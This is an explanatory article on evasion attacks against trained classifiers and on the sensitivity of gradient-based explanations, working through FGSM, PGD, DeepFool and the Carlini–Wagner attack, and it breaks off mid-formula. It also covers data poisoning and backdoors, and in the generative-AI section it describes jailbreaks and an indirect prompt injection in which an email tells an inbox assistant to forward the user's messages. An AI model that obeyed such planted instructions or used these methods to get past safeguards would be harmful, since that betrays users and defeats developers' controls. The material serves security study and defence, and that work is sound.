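# Evasion attacks on trained machine-learning models and the sensitivity analysis of explanations

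## Trained models, attacks on their inputs, and explanations of their outputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule derived from examples, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applications into approvals and refusals. In an evasion attack, someone changes the input to a trained classifier so that it gives a wrong output. In a sensitivity analysis of explanations, someone also changes the input slightly, but then checks whether the stated reasons for the output stay the same. Evasion attacks belong to computer security, and sensitivity analysis of explanations belongs to explainable AI. Both rely on the rate at which a model's output changes with each part of its input, and each field has borrowed methods from the other.

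### A classifier and its input gradient

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Evasion attacks and explanations both leave the trained weights fixed and vary only the input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or the entries on a form.

The model computes a score, S(x), for each class. The softmax function can turn these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A model with two classes can instead compare a single score with a threshold. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) treats a file as legitimate if its score is below zero and as malicious otherwise. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary.

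The input gradient is the list of rates ∂S/∂xᵢ at which the score changes as each feature xᵢ changes. It gives an estimate of what a small perturbation δ, added to the input, will do:

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

An attacker chooses δ to push that sum in the wrong direction, while someone who wants an explanation looks at the rates to see which features the score depends on.

A toy bank model makes this concrete. The loan form, pets included, follows an example in Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*; the weights are invented. With salary in units of €10,000, the score is

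S = 1.0 · salary − 0.4 · loans + 0.4 · pets − 2.9

and the bank approves any application that scores zero or more. An applicant with a salary of €30,000, two open loans and no pets scores 3.0 − 0.8 + 0 − 2.9 = −0.7, a refusal. The input gradient is (1.0, −0.4, 0.4), which is just the list of weights. That holds for every linear model, and it means that every applicant gets the same gradient. In a deep network the gradient differs from input to input, and the speed at which its direction turns as the input moves is the curvature. Much of the trouble with explanations comes from curvature.

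Gradients of the loss also appear in both fields. A loss measures how wrong an output is, given the correct label. Classifiers usually use minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, where class 1 is correct and P₂ is the probability of class 2, the gradient of this loss is P₂ · (∇S₂ − ∇S₁), where ∇ stands for the whole list of rates. The loss gradient therefore combines the gradients of both scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The choice between score and loss can matter. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to represent what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the class score because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes.

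### How large is a small change?

Three norms are commonly used to measure how small a perturbation is. Suppose a perturbation to a three-pixel image raises the first pixel by 3, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 7 |

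The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in the chosen norm. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a limit on the L2 or L∞ norm normally changes all the pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, while a limit on the L1 norm changes a few pixels a lot, which looks like grains of salt and pepper.

### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

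aᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

For images, Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign and draw the result as a picture called a saliency map. In a colour image, each pixel has three values, and they keep the largest.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's actual value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) uses the approximation given above to justify multiplying the gradient by the input. Setting a feature to zero is the perturbation δᵢ = −xᵢ, so xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ estimates how much the score would fall without that feature.

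The two formulas can disagree even when the model is linear. For the loan applicant, the gradient is (1.0, −0.4, 0.4), while gradient times input is (3.0, −0.8, 0). The value for pets is zero in the second list because the applicant has none, although adding pets would raise the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one. Their example is an investor with $100,000 in a fund that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 in one that returns 10 times. An extra dollar would earn more in the second fund, but the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues cite adversarial perturbations as a practical use of local attribution, but they think people who ask for an explanation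 usually want the global kind.

Gradient times input has a weakness of its own: it extrapolates from the slope at a single point all the way to zero, and the slope may change on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. Both formulas therefore give x no importance, although the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ (often a black image) to the actual input:

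aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

A drawback of integrated gradients is that someone has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients credit each feature with ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but give all the credit to the second feature when it is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines, but a user who sees only the final numbers cannot tell which baseline was used.

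Other explanation methods do not use gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) summarises the method as sampling neighbouring inputs, fitting a linear model with few terms to the classifier's predictions for them, and treating features with large coefficients as important.

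SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the score when it is added. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result depends on what the model is given in place of the features that have not been added yet.

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's output by giving the closest input that would have received a different one. For the loan applicant, whose numbers of loans and pets must be whole, that input is the same form with a salary €7,000 higher.

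LIME and the sampling version of SHAP need only the model's outputs (black-box access), whereas the three gradient formulas require full knowledge of the model (white-box access).

### The attacker and the explanation auditor

Freiesleben puts the loan applicant in two roles. As someone seeking an explanation, the applicant wants to know what to change in their life, or whether there are grounds to contest the refusal. As an attacker, the applicant wants to change the form so that the loan is approved without changing anything in their life. In the toy model, claiming two pets raises the score from −0.7 to 0.1, and the bank is unlikely to ask for proof. By any of the three norms, this lie is a change of size 2 and the €7,000 raise is a change of size 0.7, but the lie is much easier for the applicant. Biggio and colleagues accordingly say that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's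 effort or cost, and that the right measure depends on the application.

An explanation auditor is anyone who tests whether explanations are stable (they change little when the input changes little) and faithful (they reflect what the model computes). An auditor at the bank might raise the salary entry by €100 and expect the same refusal for the same reasons. The toy model passes this test because its gradient does not change and the salary's share under gradient times input rises only from 3.0 to 3.01.

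Suppose a hospital uses a deep network to score scans for tumours. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an attribution could show a doctor which part of an image led to a recommendation, so that the doctor can allow for the model's strengths and weaknesses. An attacker, perhaps someone making a false insurance claim, wants to change a healthy scan invisibly so that the network reports a tumour. An auditor makes an equally small change and hopes that the diagnosis and the highlighted region stay the same. If the highlight moves from the suspected tumour to the edge of the picture but the diagnosis does not change, explanation sensitivity is high.

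Trying a few random changes may not be enough to find such a jump. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared how random and computed changes affect predictions, using handwritten digits with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. An auditor who wants to know the worst case therefore has to search for it, much as an attacker does.

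### 2013

Both uses of the gradient are older than deep learning's success with images. Biggio and Roli date the first evasion attacks on learned models to 2004, when researchers showed how to get spam past linear filters. The idea was to keep the message readable by first altering the words with the largest weights in the filter. In a linear model those weights are the input gradient, so a list of the words to alter also explained the filter's decision. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation, which they described as showing how to move a data point to change its label. They tried it on a model that predicts whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Of ten molecular substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful, nine generally had positive gradients. This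 is decent evidence that gradients can carry real information about a problem, at least in a model with 142 meaningful features.

Three papers then appeared in 2013. In one, Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past nonlinear detectors, which some researchers had thought were robust. Biggio and Roli recall that the work began with asking which features mattered most to a sample's classification, which is a question of attribution, and how to change those features.

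According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret what networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see the object or the background transformed. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. A leading network labelled the altered images as ostriches, though it had recognised the originals correctly. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

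In the same month, December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient saliency maps for deep networks. They noted that the size of the gradient shows which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most, which is information an attacker could also use. They expected those pixels to lie on the object, and their results gave this some support. Using the maps to locate objects in a localisation contest, they had an error rate of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels. The winner, trained for the task, had an error rate of 29.9%.

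The gradient of a deep network could roughly locate the object in a picture, but gradients could also lead to changes that no viewer would notice and that had no visible connection with the object. Even if the computation is the same, findings about one use may not carry over to the other. An attacker can run the model on the altered input and see whether the label has changed, so a crude gradient is good enough if the attack works. Explanations have no comparable test. Ancona and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues both observe that when an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the attribution method or in the model.

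## How attacks are classified, and which ones count as evasion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

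NIST (2026) released a draft of a newer edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft keeps these dimensions but focuses on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers) and includes a new index of attacks on them. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". The March 2025 edition remains the latest final one.

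### The four dimensions

Attacks can be classified by the stage of learning at which they occur. Some occur during training, and others, including evasion attacks, occur during deployment, when the finished model is in use.

Attacks on predictive AI can be classified by the attacker's goal, which may be an availability breakdown (other people cannot use the system when they need it), an integrity violation (the system performs wrongly in a way that suits the attacker) or a privacy compromise (information about the training data or the model leaks). Evasion is an integrity violation. Some attacks that send crafted inputs to a deployed model are therefore not evasion. An energy-latency attack, for example, uses crafted inputs to make the model slower and use more power, which is an attack on availability.

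*Capabilities.* Attackers may control some of the training data, the model's weights, its source code or the test data (the inputs the trained model receives). They may also have query access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth item on the list, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels. Evasion requires control of test data, and a black-box attacker relies on query access to find which changes work. Vassilev and colleagues list black-box evasion separately in their index.

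Attacks can be classified by what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the training data and the model. They justify this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker may see the model's output scores or just its labels. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has an intermediate level of knowledge, and may know a network's design but not its weights. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and hope that the same input fools the real one.

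In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker tries to make the model output a specific wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. A universal attack uses a single perturbation that works on most inputs.

### Evasion and its neighbours

The loan applicant who falsely claims two pets is carrying out an evasion attack, because the bank has already trained its model, the applicant controls only the answers on the form, and the result is a wrong approval.

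Suppose that, before training, someone adds invented records to the bank's data, showing customers with many pets who always repaid their loans. This attack, called data poisoning, would lead training to give pets a larger weight, and the model would misjudge honest applicants as well. If the bank used a more flexible model, the invented records could train it to approve any form with a salary of exactly €12,345. This would be a backdoor attack, and an accomplice could later use its trigger by typing in that figure. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

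Privacy attackers want information and do not need a wrong output. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and in model extraction, they try to copy the model. If the bank revealed its scores, four forms would be enough to copy the toy model. A blank form scores −2.9, a form with only a €10,000 salary scores −1.9, one with only a loan scores −3.3, and one with only a pet scores −2.5. Subtracting the blank form's score from each of the others gives the three weights. Extraction is much harder in general, but Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who copied logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks from online services, and they add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. For example, an applicant who has recovered the weights can plan the lie about the pets as a white-box attacker.

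| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of test data, or query access |
| Energy-latency | Deployment | Availability | Query access |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of training data and test data |
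| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of the model's weights |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Usually query access |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |

### Evasion outside the laboratory

Most published evasion attacks are demonstrations by researchers, but Vassilev and colleagues also report some by criminals. Several US states used ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities from their faces, to screen claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. Later, according to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

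The figure of 80,000 includes only attempts the company noticed, not any that succeeded unnoticed. Many of these attempts also fit poorly with the usual picture of an adversarial example, since holding up a photograph of another person is not a small change to one's own face. Vassilev and colleagues count the cases as evasion because the fraudsters changed the input to a deployed model to get a wrong answer. Under a stricter definition, which requires an adversarial example to be close to a real input, the wigs fit better than the photographs.

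The other prominent case involves a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. The detector combines several models that examine an image of the page, and it passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 of these uncertain pages and identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the images, without using optimisation.

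These methods fall outside the threat model of most gradient-based attacks, which assumes full knowledge of the model and a small perturbation budget. A phisher can make visible changes to a page as long as it still deceives a hurried visitor. A norm can also be a poor measure of what that visitor notices. Cropping one pixel from the left of a row of alternating black and white pixels shifts the rest over, which changes every pixel by the largest possible amount, yet the picture looks the same. A detector that resists every perturbation within a small L∞ budget may therefore fail on a cropped page.

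Gradient methods can also produce changes that nobody could make. In the loan example, the smallest increase in pets that leads to approval is 1.75, but the form takes only whole numbers. The problem is worse for malware, because the altered program still has to run. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research groups that applied methods designed for continuous data, such as images, to network traffic and similar data, and found the resulting adversarial examples infeasible.

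Some attackers may still use gradients, though. The 4,600 pages came from a single product and included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A strong attack aims to make the detector confidently judge a page safe, and such a page would not have been in that queue.

Some attackers have moved beyond manual tricks without needing gradients. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers had AI agents test malicious code against several security products and look for new techniques in published research. Security products use many rules besides learned classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence about evasion, but it suggests that systematic search with black-box access is a realistic threat.

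White-box tests remain useful for judging defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with attacks tailored to each. A white-box test can show that a defence is weak even if no criminal has yet broken it. The wigs and cropped pages are better evidence of how often attacks will happen and what they will look like, which a white-box test cannot estimate.

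### Why generative AI has separate classes

Vassilev and colleagues do not list evasion as a class of attack on generative AI. They include poisoning and backdoor attacks, as they do for predictive AI, but the main attacks on deployed systems are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

One reason for the change is that a large language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, which may contain the developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page the system has retrieved. Anyone who can write part of that text can try to add instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

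In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on what the system may produce, for example by asking it to play a character with no rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the system will read later, and the victim is often the user. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to the attacker, and an assistant that reads the inbox might obey it. For this case, Vassilev and colleagues add a capability called resource control, which means control over the documents or web pages the system takes in.

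They also add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting a system to produce output its owner has tried to prevent. An adversarial example causes a misclassification: a person would still give the input its correct label, but the model gives it another. A jailbreak can succeed even when the chatbot answers a dangerous question accurately, because the owner did not want it to answer at all. A jailbreak may also have no original input to compare with. A long role-play prompt, for example, is not a slightly altered version of another prompt, so a perturbation budget has little meaning for it.

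Much evasion now goes by other names. Some jailbreaks use gradients or random search to find a string of characters that makes a language model comply, and Vassilev and colleagues note the similarity to evasion attacks on predictive models. Some of these strings work with many requests and transfer to other models, as universal perturbations can. Developers also use classifiers to screen prompts and answers, and an attacker can try to evade those classifiers in the ordinary sense. When someone uses a language model as a classifier, for instance to sort reviews into positive and negative, the older definition of evasion applies unchanged.

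Evasion and jailbreaking can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues' discussion of evasion includes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters. The chatbot then gives harmful information that it withholds when the word is written in plain English. By their definitions, this attack is also a jailbreak.

### No class for attacks on explanations

Neither half of the taxonomy has a class for attacks on explanations, and Vassilev and colleagues do not treat explanations as a possible target. They discuss explainability as a property that can conflict with robustness, and as a tool that, for example, attackers can use to design backdoors and defenders can use to detect them.

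An attacker could move the highlight on the hospital scan away from the tumour without changing the diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and to produce predictions that serve the attacker. If the hospital bought the system partly for its explanations, the system has misperformed, but the attack meets only half of the definition because the prediction has not changed. Their glossary uses a looser standard, defining an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior". Widening the definition of integrity slightly could cover attacks on explanations without adding a new attacker goal or capability to the classification.

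European law has a similar gap. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks, model flaws and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". This definition of evasion does not require the change to be small, so wigs and cropped pages would qualify. It is less clear whether a model makes a "mistake" when its prediction is right and only the explanation has changed. As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

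### Changing the input or changing the model

Researchers in explainable AI have their own taxonomies. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) reviewed more than 50 papers and listed ten common attacks. They write an explanation as g(f, x), where f is the model, x is the input and g is the explanation method. An attacker who wants a different explanation can therefore change the input, the model or both.

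Their notation makes it easy to compare evasion with an explanation attack. In both cases the attacker replaces x with a similar input x′ and leaves f alone. The aims are different:

Evasion attack: f(x) ≠ f(x′)

Explanation attack: f(x) ≈ f(x′) and g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′)

Baniecki and Biecek call the altered input an "adversarial example" in both cases, but the term is clearer if kept for inputs that the model misclassifies. Most attacks on their list fall into four families, which differ in what the attacker changes.

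| Family | What changes | Is the model still the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input | Yes |
| Data poisoning | A dataset | Yes, if only the explanation method uses the data; no, if the model trains on them |
| Model manipulation | The model | No |
| Backdoor | The model and the input | No |

Data poisoning appears in both forms because some explanation methods, such as SHAP, need data of their own. Changing these data can change the explanation even when the model and the input stay the same. Baniecki and Biecek also list an attack that replaces the explanation method g.

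A model's owner can also make its explanations misleading, but this is not evasion, because an evasion attacker leaves the trained model unchanged.

A backdoor attack can look just like evasion to someone who sees only the deployed system. Vassilev and colleagues cite an example of each, both involving glasses. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or take them for someone else. Nobody had tampered with those systems, so this was evasion. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face recognition systems during training so that objects such as sunglasses and earrings acted as triggers. This was a backdoor attack, because the sunglasses would have had no special effect without the poisoning.

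The distinction also affects what an explanation auditor can find out. A sensitivity analysis compares g(f, x) with g(f, x′) for a single model f. If someone altered the model beforehand, both explanations come from the altered model, so they may agree and still be misleading.

### Prediction and explanation

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano classify changes to the input by whether they alter the prediction and whether they alter the explanation.

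| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction kept** | The result an auditor hopes for after a small change | Explanation attack |
| **Prediction changed** | Evasion that the explanation does not reveal | Evasion with a visible change in the explanation |

Baniecki and Biecek list backdoor attacks for three of these four combinations. A "fooling" attack keeps the prediction and changes the explanation. A "red-herring" attack changes both. A "full disguise" attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation, so someone who checks the explanation sees nothing unusual. An attacker who can change only the input can aim for the same three results.

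An ordinary evasion attacker does not care about the explanation, so the attack can fall in either cell of the bottom row, and which one may depend on the explanation method. When the loan applicant falsely claims two pets, the refusal becomes an approval. The gradient does not change, so an auditor who uses gradients sees the same explanation. Gradient times input changes from (3.0, −0.8, 0) to (3.0, −0.8, 0.8), so only an auditor who uses this method sees the pets as a reason for the approval and has reason to ask about them.

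The top row needs a threshold because an explanation can change by any amount, whereas a predicted class either changes or does not. If the applicant claims only one pet, the score rises to −0.3 and the bank still refuses the loan. Under gradient times input, the value for pets goes from 0 to 0.4. This could count as a minor adjustment to a stable explanation or as a new reason. Baniecki and Biecek write the condition as g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) and describe the two explanations as visibly different, which leaves open how large the difference has to be.

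The grid also compares explanations only with each other, so an unfaithful explanation that stays the same after a small change goes in the top left cell along with the faithful ones.

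## How an evasion attack is computed from the input gradient

Take a linear model with three input features, weights w = (3, −1, 0.5) and a bias (a constant added to the score) of −1:

S(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

The model assigns the positive class to any input that scores above 0. The input x = (1, 2, 2) scores 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, so an attacker who wants the negative label has to lower the score by 1.

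The input gradient is the list of weights. Dividing their absolute values by the total, 4.5, gives the saliency map (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). The weights also determine the smallest attack, which differs for each norm. The table rounds the attack sizes down slightly.

| Norm | Cheapest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.222, +0.222, −0.222) | 0.222 |
| L2 | (−0.293, +0.098, −0.049) | 0.312 |
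| L1 | (−0.333, 0, 0) | 0.333 |

Under L∞, the budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker moves all three by the full amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Each unit of budget then lowers the score by 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. Under L1, the features share the budget, so the attacker uses all of it on x₁, where a unit of change lowers the score by 3, compared with only 1 for x₂. Under L2, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, along −w. The squared length of w is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, so the step −w/10.25 lowers the score by exactly 1.

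### The dual norm

These three results are cases of one rule. If g is the gradient of a linear score, the largest change that a perturbation of size ε can make to the score is ε times the dual norm of g:

largest |Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ| with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation can change S by more than the budget times ‖g‖_q, and the perturbations in the table reach this limit. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore |S(x)| / ‖g‖_q, which gives 1/4.5, 1/3.2 and 1/3 in the example. In a deep network, the same rule gives the worst change under the linear approximation at x.

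As with the loan applicant's false pets, the label flips but the gradient does not change, so the saliency map is still (0.67, 0.22, 0.11). The model is easy to evade, yet its gradient explanation is perfectly stable, because that stability depends on curvature, which is zero in any linear model. How easy the model is to evade depends on the score and the size of the gradient. The map does not show how close the input is to the boundary. With a bias of −1.9, the score would be 0.1 and a tenth of the budget would be enough to flip the label, but the map would be the same.

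Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L∞ case to explain why such small perturbations fool image classifiers. If an input has n features and the weights have average magnitude m, a budget of ε can change the score by up to εmn. This change grows with the number of features, although no single feature moves by more than ε. If the example had 3,000 features instead of three, with the same average weight and the same score of 1, a budget of about 0.000222 would be enough to bring the score to zero.

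Random noise is a poor attack because most of its effects cancel in the same sum. If each feature moves up or down by ε at random, the typical total change in the score grows only with the square root of n. With 3,000 weights of equal size, a computed perturbation changes the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the L∞ rule to any network. The objective is the highest loss within an L∞ budget, and the update is a single step:

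x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and the sign function replaces each rate with +1, −1 or 0. The method stops after this step, whether or not the predicted label has changed. With ε = 0.25, the method turns the input (1, 2, 2) into (0.75, 2.25, 1.75), which scores −0.125.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

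Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and the paper computes where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one piece to another. This line crosses many pieces, more than lines in random directions do, so the network is not linear around the image. But the number of pieces does not show how wrong the linear estimate is, since neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give more direct evidence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They found that the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to do about as well as an attack with many small steps when the budget is small, but not when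 it is large.

A curved score with one feature shows what can go wrong. Let u be the change to that feature and let the score be

S(u) = 1 − 8u + 12u²

The score starts at 1, falls to 0 at u = 1/6, reaches its minimum at u = 1/3 and is positive again beyond u = 1/2. With a budget of 0.6, FGSM moves in one step to u = 0.6, where the score is 0.52. The attack fails, although any u between 1/6 and 1/2 would have worked. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports a similar problem with real images. On some datasets, FGSM failed to fool the classifier on some images, however large ε was.

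### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same objective as FGSM but recomputes the gradient at each step. The version Mądry and colleagues used works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every feature by a small step α in the direction given by the sign of its rate.
3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
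4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If there is computing time to spare, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

On the curved score, an attack that starts at u = 0 with α = 0.15 reaches u = 0.15 after one step and u = 0.30 after two, where the score is −0.32 and the label has changed.

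PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, but a much higher one could exist elsewhere within the budget. To look for one, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, although they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

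They also measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network, trained to resist attacks, classified 87.3% of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. Later attacks seem to lower accuracy only slightly further. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, a network from the same work has 44.04% accuracy under a newer and stronger set of attacks.

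A drawback of PGD is that it requires choosing the budget ε in advance. A successful run shows that ε is large enough to fool the model, but not whether a smaller budget would also work.

### DeepFool

DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the model as linear at the current point, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear model, and repeats from the new point. With two classes, the step is

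δ = −S(x) / ‖∇S(x)‖₂² · ∇S(x)

For the three-feature model, DeepFool's step is −w/10.25, and this single step gives the smallest L2 attack. On the curved score, DeepFool moves to u = 0.125, then 0.1625, then 0.1666, approaching the boundary at 1/6. This iteration is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

The loop stops when the label changes, but the perturbed input can approach the boundary without ever crossing it, as in the example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this gives u = 0.17, where the score is slightly negative.

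With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each of the other classes by dividing the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score by the Euclidean length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest class. To measure distance in another norm, it divides by the dual norm of the gradient difference instead.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs. DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.19% of the image's length, against 4.7% for FGSM, but took 800 milliseconds each to compute instead of 80. Some of the difference in size arises because FGSM is built for L∞ but was measured in L2, and because it used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. Many images probably needed a much smaller ε.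 On CIFAR-10, the older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations almost as small as DeepFool's but took over 50 seconds for each, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

At each iteration, DeepFool takes the step that appears shortest, so it may miss a smaller perturbation in another direction. It also stops just across the decision boundary, where rounding the pixel values to save the image could undo the attack. It accepts any wrong label, so it is not useful to an attacker who wants a particular one.

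### The Carlini–Wagner attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents what is usually called the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack aims for a chosen class and can push the input well past the decision boundary. It has versions for L2, L∞ and L0, which counts how many features change. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states the underlying problem as minimising the distance D(x, x + δ), subject to the model giving x + δ the target label and every feature staying between 0 and 1.

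Gradient descent cannot work directly with the condition on the label, because a label gives no sign of getting closer until it flips. The attack replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise D(x, x′) + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max(0, highest score of any other class − score of the target class)

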